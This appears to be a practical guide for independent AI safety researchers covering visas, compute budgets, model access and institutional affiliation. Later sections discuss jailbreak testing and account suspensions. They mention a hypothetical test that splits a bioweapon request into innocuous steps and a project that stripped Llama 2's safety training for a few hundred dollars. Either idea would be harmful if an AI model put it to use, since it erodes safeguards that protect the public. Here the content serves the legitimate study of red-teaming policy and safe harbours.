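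B can't easily avoid the question by entering as a visitor, because a year of paid research in Berkeley looks a lot like work. But the grant isn't enough like a job to qualify B for most work visas.

Fiscal sponsorship can supply the missing job only under Model A, where the fiscal sponsor could file a petition as B's employer. A charity that runs a payroll may still be unwilling to sponsor a visa, so B should ask before applying for fiscal sponsorship.

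### The US routes

| Route | Who files | What they must show | Length | Can a fiscal sponsor file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | An employer | A job that needs a degree in a related field | Up to three years at first | Yes, if it employs B |
| O-1A | An employer or US agent | B's extraordinary ability and planned work | Up to three years at first | Yes, as employer or possibly agent |
| J-1 | B, with a form from an approved exchange organisation | A suitable placement and enough money | Up to five years for a research scholar | Only if the State Department has approved it to run exchanges |
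| B-1 | B | A short visit for a permitted purpose | Usually up to six months | No, but it can write a letter |
| EB-1A | B | Extraordinary ability, judged more strictly | Permanent | Not needed |
| EB-2 NIW | B | An advanced degree or exceptional ability, and work in the national interest | Permanent | Not needed |

### H-1B

The H-1B is the standard visa for graduate jobs. It is usually limited to six years in total, according to Adhikari Law's *H-1B Cap-Exempt*.

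The Department of Homeland Security's *Modernizing H-1B Requirements, Providing Flexibility in the F-1 Program* (2024) set the current rules, which took effect in January 2025. The employer must have a genuine position available on the requested start date, but it does not have to describe B's daily assignments for the whole period, which is helpful for research. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) may ask for contracts and visit the workplace, and it can deny or revoke the petition if the employer refuses a visit.

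Most employers face an annual cap on H-1B visas. The US issues 65,000 a year and another 20,000 to people with advanced degrees, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reports. The extra places are for people with US degrees, so they would not help B if all of B's degrees were Indian. Employers enter their candidates in a lottery each March for jobs that start in October. About one in three succeeded in the lottery for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the law firm Duane Morris, and the government has since changed the draw to favour higher-paid jobs. If B won a grant in December 2026 and then succeeded in the lottery, B could start work in October 2027 at the earliest.

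The employer must also pay at least the local prevailing wage for the occupation. After a 7% sponsorship fee and the employer's payroll tax, B's grant would support a salary of about $86,400, before health insurance. That may be below the prevailing wage for an AI research job in Berkeley. The Labor Department calculates separate, often lower, wage levels for universities and research nonprofits, so B's fiscal sponsor should check which figure applies before it agrees to file.

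B could instead set up a company and have it file the petition. The Department of Homeland Security allows this even when the worker controls the company, but it limits the first approval and the first extension to 18 months each. Eighteen months is enough for B's grant. But an ordinary company would still have to enter the lottery and pay B the prevailing wage.

### Whether an umbrella nonprofit is a research organisation

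Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they can file at any time of year and skip the lottery. B's case therefore depends largely on whether a fiscal sponsor counts as a research organisation.

In the most relevant court case, *Open Society Institute v. U.S. Citizenship & Immigration Services* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021), a large grantmaking foundation argued that it was exempt from the H-1B cap. The foundation wanted to hire a lawyer, which did not rule out the exemption because eligibility depends on the employer, not the job. But the rule at the time covered only nonprofits "primarily engaged" in research. USCIS decided that the foundation's main activity was making grants and that its research was secondary at best, and the judge upheld that decision.

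The foundation had submitted plenty of evidence, but little of it showed how much research its own staff did:

- It supplied six public health reports. They covered ten years and had only five of its employees as authors.
- It listed 65 current research projects without the staff or time each one took.
- Its tax forms mentioned research, but it provided no research budget.
- Some publications had outside co-authors, and the foundation did not show that its own staff had done most of the writing.

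Previous approvals did not protect it either. By the foundation's account, USCIS had granted 12 of its petitions in 2018 without questioning the exemption.

The test became easier in January 2025. Research now only has to be a "fundamental activity" of the nonprofit, so an organisation can also do other things on a similar scale. The definition of research is broad and includes the social sciences and humanities, so an AI governance project could count as well as a technical one.

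The Department of Homeland Security still describes exempt nonprofits as ones that "conduct research". This favours Model A, under which the researchers are on the fiscal sponsor's own staff. A charity that mostly uses Model C looks more like the Open Society Institute.

Ashgro seems to have a reasonable case. It uses Model A, specialises in AI safety, and spent only about 13% of its 2024 budget on management. But some of its projects teach or organise events, so it would need to show how many of its staff do research and how much of its spending goes to research. A generalist like the Players Philanthropy Fund would find this much harder. No AI safety fiscal sponsor appears to have published a successful claim to the exemption, so B would want to see an approval notice or a lawyer's opinion before relying on the exemption.

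B has two other ways to qualify. One is through a formal affiliation agreement with a university, which can make a nonprofit exempt. According to Duane Morris, the nonprofit must have an active working relationship with the university for research or education, and one of its fundamental activities must be to contribute directly to the university's mission. BERI looks like a plausible candidate because it works with university groups, but it would still need a suitable agreement.

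The other way is open to an employer that is not exempt, which can file outside the cap if B will spend at least half of their working time on essential work that supports an exempt organisation's mission. A fiscal sponsor might qualify if B spent three days a week on a project with a Berkeley laboratory. The laboratory would have to confirm the arrangement, and B would have less time for their own research.

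### Two six-figure fees

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on H-1B hires from outside the US (Accounting Today, *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority*, 2026). B would be one of these hires.

In June 2026, a judge struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas as an illegal tax, in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July, an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed. The administration renewed it in September anyway, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026). Around the start of October, a federal judge in California threw out the policies for implementing the fee because the agencies had not followed the required procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

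B's employer would therefore probably not have to pay the charge in December 2026, but a successful appeal could bring it back. The exemption for research organisations would not help in that case, because the original charge also applied to employers exempt from the cap.

In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed another fee on a different legal basis. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to every petition subject to the cap, payable on filing. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* that the department calculated the fee by dividing about $8.8 billion in annual immigration costs by the 85,000 visas available. The department estimates that the fee would have a significant economic effect on 76% of the small organisations it analysed. An immigration lawyer told Osmonbekov that this fee has a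 better chance of surviving in court because the department is following the normal rule-making process.

The public had 30 days to comment, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. If it issues one, a fiscal sponsor under the cap could not realistically hire B, because the fee would exceed the grant. An exempt research organisation would not have to pay the fee.

### O-1A

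The O-1A is for people with extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual cap, lottery or prevailing-wage requirement. Researchers cannot file the petition themselves. Under the regulation, reproduced in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(o)*, an employer must file it, or a US agent can if the researcher works for several organisations or is normally self-employed.

B needs either a major international award or evidence that meets at least three of eight criteria:

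- recognised prizes for excellence in the field
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievement
- published material about B's work
- judging other people's work, for example as a peer reviewer
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- a critical role in a distinguished organisation
- high pay compared with others in the field.

According to USCIS's *O-1 Beneficiaries* (2025), an officer first checks whether the evidence meets the minimum and then judges the record as a whole, so meeting three O-1 criteria is not enough by itself. A researcher with several conference papers and regular reviewing work might easily meet two. The third is often original contributions, for which the researcher would need to show that other people had used or built on the work. Letters from independent experts can help. A promising researcher with one workshop paper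 should probably wait before applying.

An agent must also submit an itinerary with dates and contracts for the planned work. An itinerary that lists only "consulting with AI laboratories" is likely to fail. B's grant agreement would be much better evidence, because it names a project and a period, and US rules allow a scientific project to be the event that someone comes for. B could add a signed agreement with a Berkeley collaborator.

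A fiscal sponsor could file as B's employer under Model A. If it only made grants to B, it might be able to act as B's agent instead, but an immigration lawyer should review the arrangement first. Northwestern University's *Individuals with Extraordinary Ability or Achievement (O-1)* explains that an O-1 can last three years at first and then be extended a year at a time. But USCIS approves only the time the planned work requires, so a 12-month grant may lead to a 12-month approval.

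For about $3,000, USCIS will respond to the petition within 15 working days, though it may respond by asking for more evidence. Legal fees normally add several thousand dollars. Together these could easily take 10% of B's grant, so B should ask the funder to cover them separately. The O-1A is still probably B's best route to Berkeley if B has a strong publication record and no research organisation offers an exempt H-1B.

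### J-1 exchange visits

The J-1 visa is for exchange visitors, including researchers. An organisation approved by the State Department to run exchanges must accept B and issue a form, which B takes to a US consulate. eCFR's *Professors and research scholars* gives one aim of the scheme as building "linkages between research and educational institutions" in the US and abroad.

A J-1 researcher does not need a salary from the host but must show enough money to live on, and the grant can help meet that requirement. Universities regularly accept visiting scholars who bring their own funding, so suggesting them to the Canadian researcher was good advice. B would need a professor willing to act as host, and many universities charge a fee or expect a doctorate.

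Most fiscal sponsors could not issue the form themselves. They would have to get State Department approval and then normally host at least five exchange visitors a year, which makes little sense for one researcher. A fiscal sponsor could still pay B while a university hosted the visit, if the university agreed to the payments.

A research scholar can stay for up to five years, but anyone who finishes early generally has to wait two years before returning in the same category. A short-term scholar can stay for up to six months and doesn't face that wait. Some exchange visitors must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. Since the US government revised its list of affected skills in December 2024, this rule has not applied to most Indians unless a government funded their visit.

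### How MATS brings fellows to Berkeley

MATS used to bring in foreign participants as business visitors. For its early 2026 programme, it told them to apply for B-1 visas, which allowed stays of up to 180 days, or to use the visa waiver for citizens of certain countries, which allowed up to 90. MATS described itself as an educational seminar and independent research programme. Participants who could not get a US visa in time could work from its London office.

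Those limits suited the 12-week programme better than the extension that followed. A fellow who stayed for another six months would have spent about nine months in the US, well beyond either limit. MATS encouraged fellows to spend the extension in London by default, but also listed Berkeley and other US cities as options.

For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS provides J-1 visas to participants from outside the US. Fellows who need one cannot participate part-time from Berkeley, but they can do so remotely or from the UK. The extension now lasts 6 or 12 months, and fellows can spend it in Berkeley, London or elsewhere. MATS pays for the extension, so fellows no longer need to find a grant halfway through the programme.

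London remains the fallback, since MATS says it can probably accommodate people there if they have trouble getting a US visa. But it is of limited use to B, who would need separate permission to do the programme in the UK, and MATS does not provide visa support for London. A British or Irish citizen would not need that permission.

Suppose B joins MATS on a J-1 and wins the $100,000 grant in the final week. The grant does not extend B's stay. J-1 visitors generally have 30 days after their programme to travel and prepare to leave, and they cannot keep working during that time. To continue in Berkeley, B would need one of the following before the programme ended:

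- a place on the MATS extension, with new dates on the J-1 form
- a transfer to another approved exchange organisation, such as a university, in the same category
- an approved petition from an employer or agent for a different visa.

MATS reports that about 80% of fellows who apply for the extension are accepted, so the extension is the most realistic option for most fellows. It also gives them time to prepare an O-1A petition. A fellow's J-1 category affects how long they can stay and when they can return, so fellows should ask which category they are in before they accept a place.

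### Short business visits

B could apply for a B-1 visa without a visa sponsor. It suits a conference, a week of meetings with collaborators or a short period of independent research. B cannot use the visa waiver because India is not in the scheme, and appointments at US consulates in India can take months to get.

The State Department generally allows visitors to do independent research if no US source pays them for it and the results do not benefit a US institution. B's grant is a problem because it comes from a US charity, and B also wants to work with people in Berkeley. A two-week visit during a year of research in Bangalore would probably be fine, especially if the grant covers work done in India. Working from Berkeley for six months would be much riskier, and a border officer could turn B away. A finding that B had worked without permission could also damage later visa applications.

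### Green cards without an employer

The EB-1A is one of two kinds of US green card that a researcher can apply for without an employer. It is for people with extraordinary ability, and its criteria are similar to those for the O-1A. Robinson Immigration Law's *Extraordinary Ability Paradox* explains that officers apply a higher standard to the EB-1A because the status is permanent. The firm suggests that some founders of AI companies get an O-1A first and apply for an EB-1A once they have more evidence. This approach also makes sense for researchers whose work is starting to attract citations.

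The EB-2 immigrant visa is for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability, and it normally requires a job offer. The government can grant a national interest waiver (NIW) of that requirement if the applicant's work has substantial merit and national importance, the applicant is well placed to advance it, and the waiver would benefit the US on balance. AI safety researchers can readily argue that their work has national importance. It is harder for an independent researcher on a 12-month grant to show that they are well placed to continue the work, but a second grant or a fiscal sponsor's letter about future funding would help.

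Neither green card category would get B to Berkeley in time for this grant. The US limits how many green cards go to people born in each country, and the queue for people born in India is several years for EB-1A and more than a decade for EB-2. An approved petition only holds B's place in the queue. The Canadian researcher would avoid the Indian queue if born in Canada. B might also avoid it if married to someone born elsewhere, because couples can usually use either partner's country of birth.

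Filing fees for a self-petition are only about $1,000 before legal costs, so B might still apply early to secure a place in the queue. A May 2026 policy change affects green card applicants who are already in the US. It would not matter to B in Bangalore, but someone who moved on an O-1A and planned to switch to a green card should ask a lawyer whether they can still do so without leaving the US.

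### The UK

The UK's Global Talent visa does not require a job. Researchers normally need an endorsement from an approved body, such as the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering or the British Academy, before they apply. They can qualify as established leaders or as people with exceptional promise, so this route is more open to early-career researchers than the O-1A. A visa holder could live on a grant, take a job or do both, for up to five years before renewing.

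An independent researcher cannot use every kind of endorsement, because some faster ones require a post at a recognised institution, a listed fellowship or a grant from an approved funder for work at a UK research organisation. B would probably have to apply through full peer review, with a CV, letters of recommendation and evidence of research achievements. A competitive grant would strengthen the application but not guarantee success.

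In 2025, the endorsement and visa together cost £766, and the compulsory health surcharge was £1,035 a year, so B would pay £1,801 for a year, or about $2,400. That is much less than an O-1A with legal fees, and B would not need an agent or an itinerary. If B has no strong preference between Berkeley and London, Global Talent is the first application to consider.

The Skilled Worker visa requires an employer with a Home Office licence. The employer must offer an eligible job and, since July 2025, normally pay at least £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher. Some recent graduates and people with doctorates qualify at lower pay. B's grant of about £75,000 would support a salary of roughly £61,000 after a 7% hosting fee and the employer's national insurance, but before pension contributions and visa charges. This is above the general minimum, though the going rate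 for the job could be higher.

Finding the employer is harder. A US fiscal sponsor with no UK operation could not hold a licence. A British fiscal host could apply for one if it would really employ B and supervise the work. An employer of record is usually unsuitable, because the Home Office limits when licensed employers can supply workers to other organisations. LISA has offered help with immigration, so B could ask whether it employs researchers under a licence or knows a charity that does.

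B may also be eligible for the India Young Professionals Scheme, which resembles the two-year visa the Canadian researcher mentioned. The scheme lets Indian citizens aged 18 to 30 with a degree and £2,530 in savings work in the UK for up to two years. They can be self-employed if they have no staff and little equipment. The government awards places by ballot, so B cannot plan a year's research around getting one, but entering costs little. A recent graduate of one of the world's highest-ranked universities outside the UK could instead use the High Potential Individual visa, which also requires no employer and lasts at least two years.

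### Germany, or staying in India

Germany offers freelancers a residence permit for up to three years, and independent scientific work can qualify. B would apply directly, usually at a German consulate in India, and show relevant qualifications, health insurance and enough money to live on. The $100,000 grant should easily meet the financial requirement.

Its main weakness is that officials often expect freelancers to have clients. B's grant agreement proves that the work has funding but not that anyone in Germany wants it. A letter from a German research group about a planned collaboration would help. If a recognised research institution would formally host B, Germany's separate permit for researchers may fit better.

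The Canadian researcher said they would also be completely happy to stay in Canada, perhaps in a city with a couple of other researchers, and work mainly with remote collaborators. B could likewise start the research from Bangalore while a Global Talent or O-1A application is under way, with an employer of record paying the salary, and visit Berkeley or London for meetings.

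## Compute accounts and access to AI models

Researcher B can rent processors and query AI models from Bangalore without a visa. A grant can give independent researchers money for compute, but they may still lack an account that lets them use enough of it, or permission to use a model in ways its ordinary terms forbid.

Suppose a researcher has $20,000 for compute and wants to run two experiments. One needs eight high-end processors for a week. The other sends a company's model thousands of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. The researcher can afford both, but a cloud provider may refuse to rent eight processors to a new account, and the AI company may close the researcher's account because of the prompts.

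### An account in one person's name

Anyone with a payment card can usually open a cloud account in minutes, but they must accept the terms and pay for whatever the account uses. The large clouds offer budget alerts, but these don't normally switch anything off. An independent researcher who accidentally left a machine with eight Nvidia H100s (processors widely used for AI) running on Amazon's cloud for a 48-hour weekend would owe about $2,640. A university would absorb that bill, but the researcher would have less money for research.

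The large clouds also limit how many processors each account can rent at once. For high-end AI processors, a new account's limit is often zero until the customer asks for more and explains why. An organisation with years of paid bills and a sales contact will usually get an increase more easily than a new customer. Smaller specialist clouds tend to have fewer hurdles, so an independent researcher might do better to start there.

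AI companies limit how fast an account can send requests to their models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers on its free tier must register a payment method to get a higher limit, even if free credits cover all their usage. OpenAI checks the card by placing a temporary $5 hold on it.

A higher limit does not guarantee that processors are available. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s rented without a commitment as sold out from February to April 2026. Customers with long contracts kept their processors, but those contracts usually required a 25% prepayment, which is hard to pay from a grant that arrives in instalments.

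Organisations can sometimes negotiate how long a provider keeps their data, but individuals generally have to accept the standard terms. Those terms could be a problem for a researcher whose prompts contain confidential interviews or unpublished ways of attacking a model.

### When a fiscal sponsor or programme holds the account

When a Model A fiscal sponsor signs for compute, the sponsor owes the bill, but overspending would still reduce the researcher's restricted fund. The sponsor's account may also have a payment history and a higher processor limit, which the researcher would lack under Model C or a direct grant.

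Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* advises research programmes to open one account and share its credits among their researchers. The programme can then add or remove people and monitor usage. But Anthropic takes action when an organisation's prompts exceed its violation thresholds, so if one researcher sent thousands of jailbreaking prompts from a shared account, an unrelated project could lose access too. A researcher planning that kind of work should first ask the fiscal sponsor for a separate account.

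A should also plan for leaving. OpenAI issues its research credits to the account and institution named in the application and will not transfer them, so A could lose any that are unspent. Logs and customised models may also be stuck in the old account unless A copies them first.

A US charity could pay B's cloud provider directly, so that part of the grant would not have to enter India. An Indian lawyer should confirm that the free compute would not itself count as a foreign contribution.

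### Who can get compute

The table shows the main routes as of early December 2026.

| Route | What it offers | Current state | Open to someone without an institution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line in a grant | Whatever the funder approves | Available | Yes, if the funder pays individuals |
| MATS | A reported $8,000 a month | Applications for January have closed | Yes |
| AI Alignment Foundation fellowship | Processors and model credits for each team | 2026 applications have closed | Yes |
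| Anthropic Fellows | About $15,000 a month | Check for the next intake | Yes, though fellows work with Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Computing resources | Runs until February 5, 2027; applications have closed | Probably |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Free time on a shared cluster | Closed to most new users | Only with a Schmidt Sciences grant |
| US national scheme (NAIRR) | Processors and credits | Check for open calls | Not alone |
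| UK national scheme (AIRR) | Time on public supercomputers | Check for open calls | Probably not alone |
| OpenAI research credits | Up to $1,000 | Reviews applications this month | No |
| Anthropic research credits | Usually $1,000 | Next review on December 7 | Apparently yes |

The simplest option is to include compute in the grant budget, because a funder that can pay A can also pay for A's compute. The UK government's Alignment Project may offer compute on top of its grants, according to OpenAI, but A would first have to find out whether it can fund an individual.

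Programmes provide compute without requiring an institutional affiliation, but only to people they select. *MATS Autumn 2026* (2026), a third-party fellowship listing, gives a compute figure of $8,000 for MATS. MATS confirms that its extension funding includes compute but doesn't give an amount. It accepts adults of any nationality.

The AI Alignment Foundation's eight-week fellowship is smaller. AE Studio, the company that runs it with the foundation, advertised six places, a $12,000 stipend and no out-of-pocket compute costs. Self-taught researchers could apply, and the fellowship was remote except for a final event in Los Angeles, so it could have suited B. It started on September 8 and should have finished in early November.

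AI companies' own fellowships can be more generous. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute and does not require a PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a similar pilot for external researchers, with a stipend, compute and mentors from OpenAI. But fellows depend on a company whose models they may want to criticise.

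The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a free cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 processors, one generation older than the H100. By September 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Even before that, CAIS had reserved its limited capacity mainly for professors. An independent researcher's best chance may be to collaborate with an academic who already has access.

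The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began in 2024, was open to researchers at US universities, nonprofits and some other organisations, so A might qualify as an employee of a fiscal sponsor but not as a private individual. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, has also generally allocated time through UK organisations. Both schemes change their calls and rules, so A and B would need to check the current terms before planning a year's work around them.

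Independent researchers may struggle to qualify for OpenAI's credit programme. OpenAI says in its call for applications that it especially wants to help people with limited financial and institutional resources, but it states in its FAQ that applicants must have an active affiliation with a university, a research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. A nonprofit's operational support does not qualify. If Ashgro employed A, A could reasonably apply as part of a nonprofit research project, but OpenAI would decide whether Ashgro qualifies. Successful applicants receive their credits about four to six weeks after each quarterly review.

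Anthropic lists no affiliation requirement for its credits and reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. But it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and does not reply to those it rejects. Applying takes little effort, but a researcher should not delay an experiment while waiting for a reply.

Larger academic offers exclude A and B. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promises free access for 100,000 researchers, but only at selected academic institutions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) adds that the offer targets mathematics and science rather than the study of AI. The offer doesn't include model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which many AI researchers say they need.

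### What $8,000 a month buys

The number of processor-hours depends heavily on the provider. The table uses prices Narahari collected in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a post on the blog of Akash, a marketplace that rents out processors. Akash's own price is from November and the others are from September. The last column assumes a 30-day month.

| Provider | Price per H100-hour | Hours for $8,000 | H100s it could run all month |
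|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, interruptible | $1.73 | 4,624 | 6.4 |
| Akash | $2.73 | 2,930 | 4.1 |
| Median of 53 providers | $3.39 | 2,360 | 3.3 |
| Amazon | $6.88 | 1,163 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft Azure, eight-processor machine | $12.29 | 651 | 0.9 |

Booking Amazon's processors in advance is cheaper, at about $5.97 an hour in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). Interruptible processors cost even less, but the provider can take them back at short notice, so they suit experiments that save their progress regularly.

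At the median price, $8,000 is enough for many experiments on existing models. One of the projects CAIS supported spent a few hundred dollars removing the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Afterward, the model refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

The rough estimates below cover some other experiments. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values in its weights. A token is a word or part of a word. The training estimates assume six operations per parameter per token and an H100 that performs 400 trillion operations a second.

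| Experiment | H100-hours | Cost | Within $8,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 83 | $280 | Easily |
| Study the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s, non-stop for a month | 1,440 | $4,900 | Yes |
| Run a 1-trillion-parameter model on 16 H100s for a week | 2,688 | $9,100 | Slightly over |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 33,333 | $113,000 | No |

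A researcher on this budget can study the internals of medium-sized models, customise them, or train many small ones to see how an unwanted behaviour develops. They can also afford to use the largest open models for a few days at a time. Training a useful model from scratch with a new method meant to make it safer would cost more than A's entire grant.

Experiments on closed models use credits rather than rented processors. If a model cost $10 per million tokens, $1,000 in credits would pay for 10,000 test conversations of 10,000 tokens each, but only 100 runs of an AI agent that used a million tokens per task. The standard credit award therefore suits questionnaires and short tests much better than long agent experiments.

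Prices can also rise during a grant. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts became almost 40% more expensive between October 2025 and March 2026. A similar rise in the median rental price would cut A's monthly hours from 2,360 to about 1,690. Asking the funder for some slack in the budget would be sensible.

Buying hardware avoids this risk but rarely makes sense for one person. A new H100 card costs about $31,000, and Narahari calculates that it would have to run continuously for around 13 months to match the cost of renting, not counting electricity and the rest of the computer. Researchers who share a machine could keep it running more of the time. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which had an October 31 deadline, offered funding for such local setups, partly because rented compute was becoming more expensive and might become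 less reliable.

### Tests that ordinary terms forbid

Credits from OpenAI or Anthropic do not exempt researchers from the company's usage policy. If OpenAI suspends a researcher who was testing safety, the researcher can appeal. Anthropic advises researchers who need an exemption to ask an Anthropic employee they already work closely with. That employee can start an internal approval process. Anthropic directs people who study jailbreaking to a bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws.

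This favours people who already know someone at the company. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model will help a user plan a biological attack if the request is split into innocent-looking steps. A friend at Anthropic who is not working on the project would not meet the condition. The bug bounty is more promising, but its rules determine which tests are allowed.

A can avoid many of these restrictions by running an open-weight model on rented processors. The model's developer cannot then close the account, although the licence and the cloud provider's terms still apply. A can also study the model's internal activity, which closed models rarely allow. However, finding a weakness in an open model does not prove that widely used closed models share it.

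### Vetted access for individuals

Independent researchers who need AI models with fewer restrictions have the clearest route in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three levels of access. Individuals on a paid plan can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, by verifying their identity and describing their work. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

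The higher levels, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are only for organisations, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access. Organisations apply once and assign places to their staff, so A might be able to get Red Team Access through a Model A fiscal sponsor. But the sponsor would have to meet stricter security requirements and convince Anthropic that its work is defensive, which few charities would do for one researcher.

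Anthropic normally keeps approved participants' data so that it can monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. By December 15, 2026, people with Defense Access must adopt a phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a model. An individual who runs automated experiments would need to set up a more complicated connection by then.

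OpenAI launched a similar scheme in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added higher levels of access for people who provide more proof that they defend computer systems. Its usage policies still apply.

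Independent researchers can therefore pass vetting, but mainly for cybersecurity. Neither scheme would help A with the biological attack test. OpenAI also selects outside testers for its own network, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes. OpenAI commissions the tests, and some members may contribute only five to ten hours a year. Joining would be a useful side project for A, but it would not let A choose the research question.

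### Legal protection for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven AI companies' policies and found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of the testing that could expose safety flaws. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could copy copyrighted work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

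It is hard to tell how common such suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect researchers' anonymity, and noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They also relied partly on conversations among people who had gone ahead with this research, which would miss anyone the rules had deterred.

They proposed two voluntary commitments by AI companies, both limited to researchers who follow published rules:

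- A legal safe harbour would stop the company from suing them, for example under US laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections.
- A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, with an independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeals process and reinstatement after mistaken suspensions.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days.

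A criminal could claim to be a researcher to get this protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, and that researchers would have to be able to justify their actions afterwards. The company alone could not decide whether someone had acted in good faith. But a promise not to sue would not prevent criminal prosecution, and reviewing someone's conduct afterwards is less reassuring when the test could produce dangerous information.

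"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies let universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) vet researchers. Each organisation would give out its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse. An umbrella nonprofit could do this for researchers who have no university. But it would need staff who could judge risky experiments, and all its researchers could lose access because of one bad decision.

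After reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered the scope ambiguous, and the word "academic" is a particular concern for independent researchers. In Stanford HAI's February 2025 policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, several of the same researchers repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They based this on their original review, so it is not separate evidence about the protections developers offered in 2025.

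The most concrete development since then came in January, when HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties, published a standard set of commitments for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised research. This covers much of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and researchers don't need a university affiliation to qualify.

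Adoption is voluntary, and a company's promises cover only AI systems it owns or controls. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not show that Anthropic has adopted the promises. A researcher should check the company's HackerOne profile for the notice that participating companies can display, and save a copy of the terms before starting.

Protection from US prosecution is also uncertain. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not be recognisable as security research in the way that breaking into an account to test its security is.

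*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends legal protection for testers but notes that companies could act before a law is passed. They could state explicitly on their websites that testing is allowed and promise not to retaliate against researchers who report flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it handles requests for lowered safeguards.

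Organisations still get the deepest access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would work as "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

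European rules may not change this soon. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. More access can make tests more reliable, but it also increases the risk of leaks and takes up company staff time. Companies therefore have reason to prefer a few organisations with security teams to hundreds of individuals. A researcher who needs to examine an unreleased model will probably have to join one of those organisations, at least for the project.

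## Institutional affiliation and credibility

Researchers who join an organisation to get access to a model usually name that organisation on their papers. The affiliation can meet a formal condition, such as a funder's rule that applicants must belong to an institution. It may also make the work more credible to readers who do not know the author. Researchers can easily check formal conditions in advance, but the evidence on credibility is mixed, and hardly any of it concerns affiliation with an umbrella nonprofit.

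### Forms of affiliation

The table ranks the main forms by how much the institution commits to. The services are typical ones, and they vary between institutions.

| Form | What the institution commits to | What the researcher may write on a paper | Typical services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment at a university or laboratory | Wages and responsibility for the work | The institution's name | Email address, library, ethics review |
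| Model A project | Wages while the grant lasts, and legal responsibility for the project | The project's name and the fiscal sponsor's, as the contract allows | Payroll, contracts, accounts |
| Visiting or affiliate post | A title for a fixed period, usually without wages | The title, for work done during the visit | Email address, library, sometimes ethics review |
| Programme fellowship | A stipend and support for some weeks or months | The programme, for work done during it | Mentor, desk, compute |
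| Membership of a research centre | Use of the space | The centre, if it gives permission | Desk, events, colleagues |
| Membership of an institute for independent scholars | Recognition as a member | The institute | Often an email address, sometimes grant administration |

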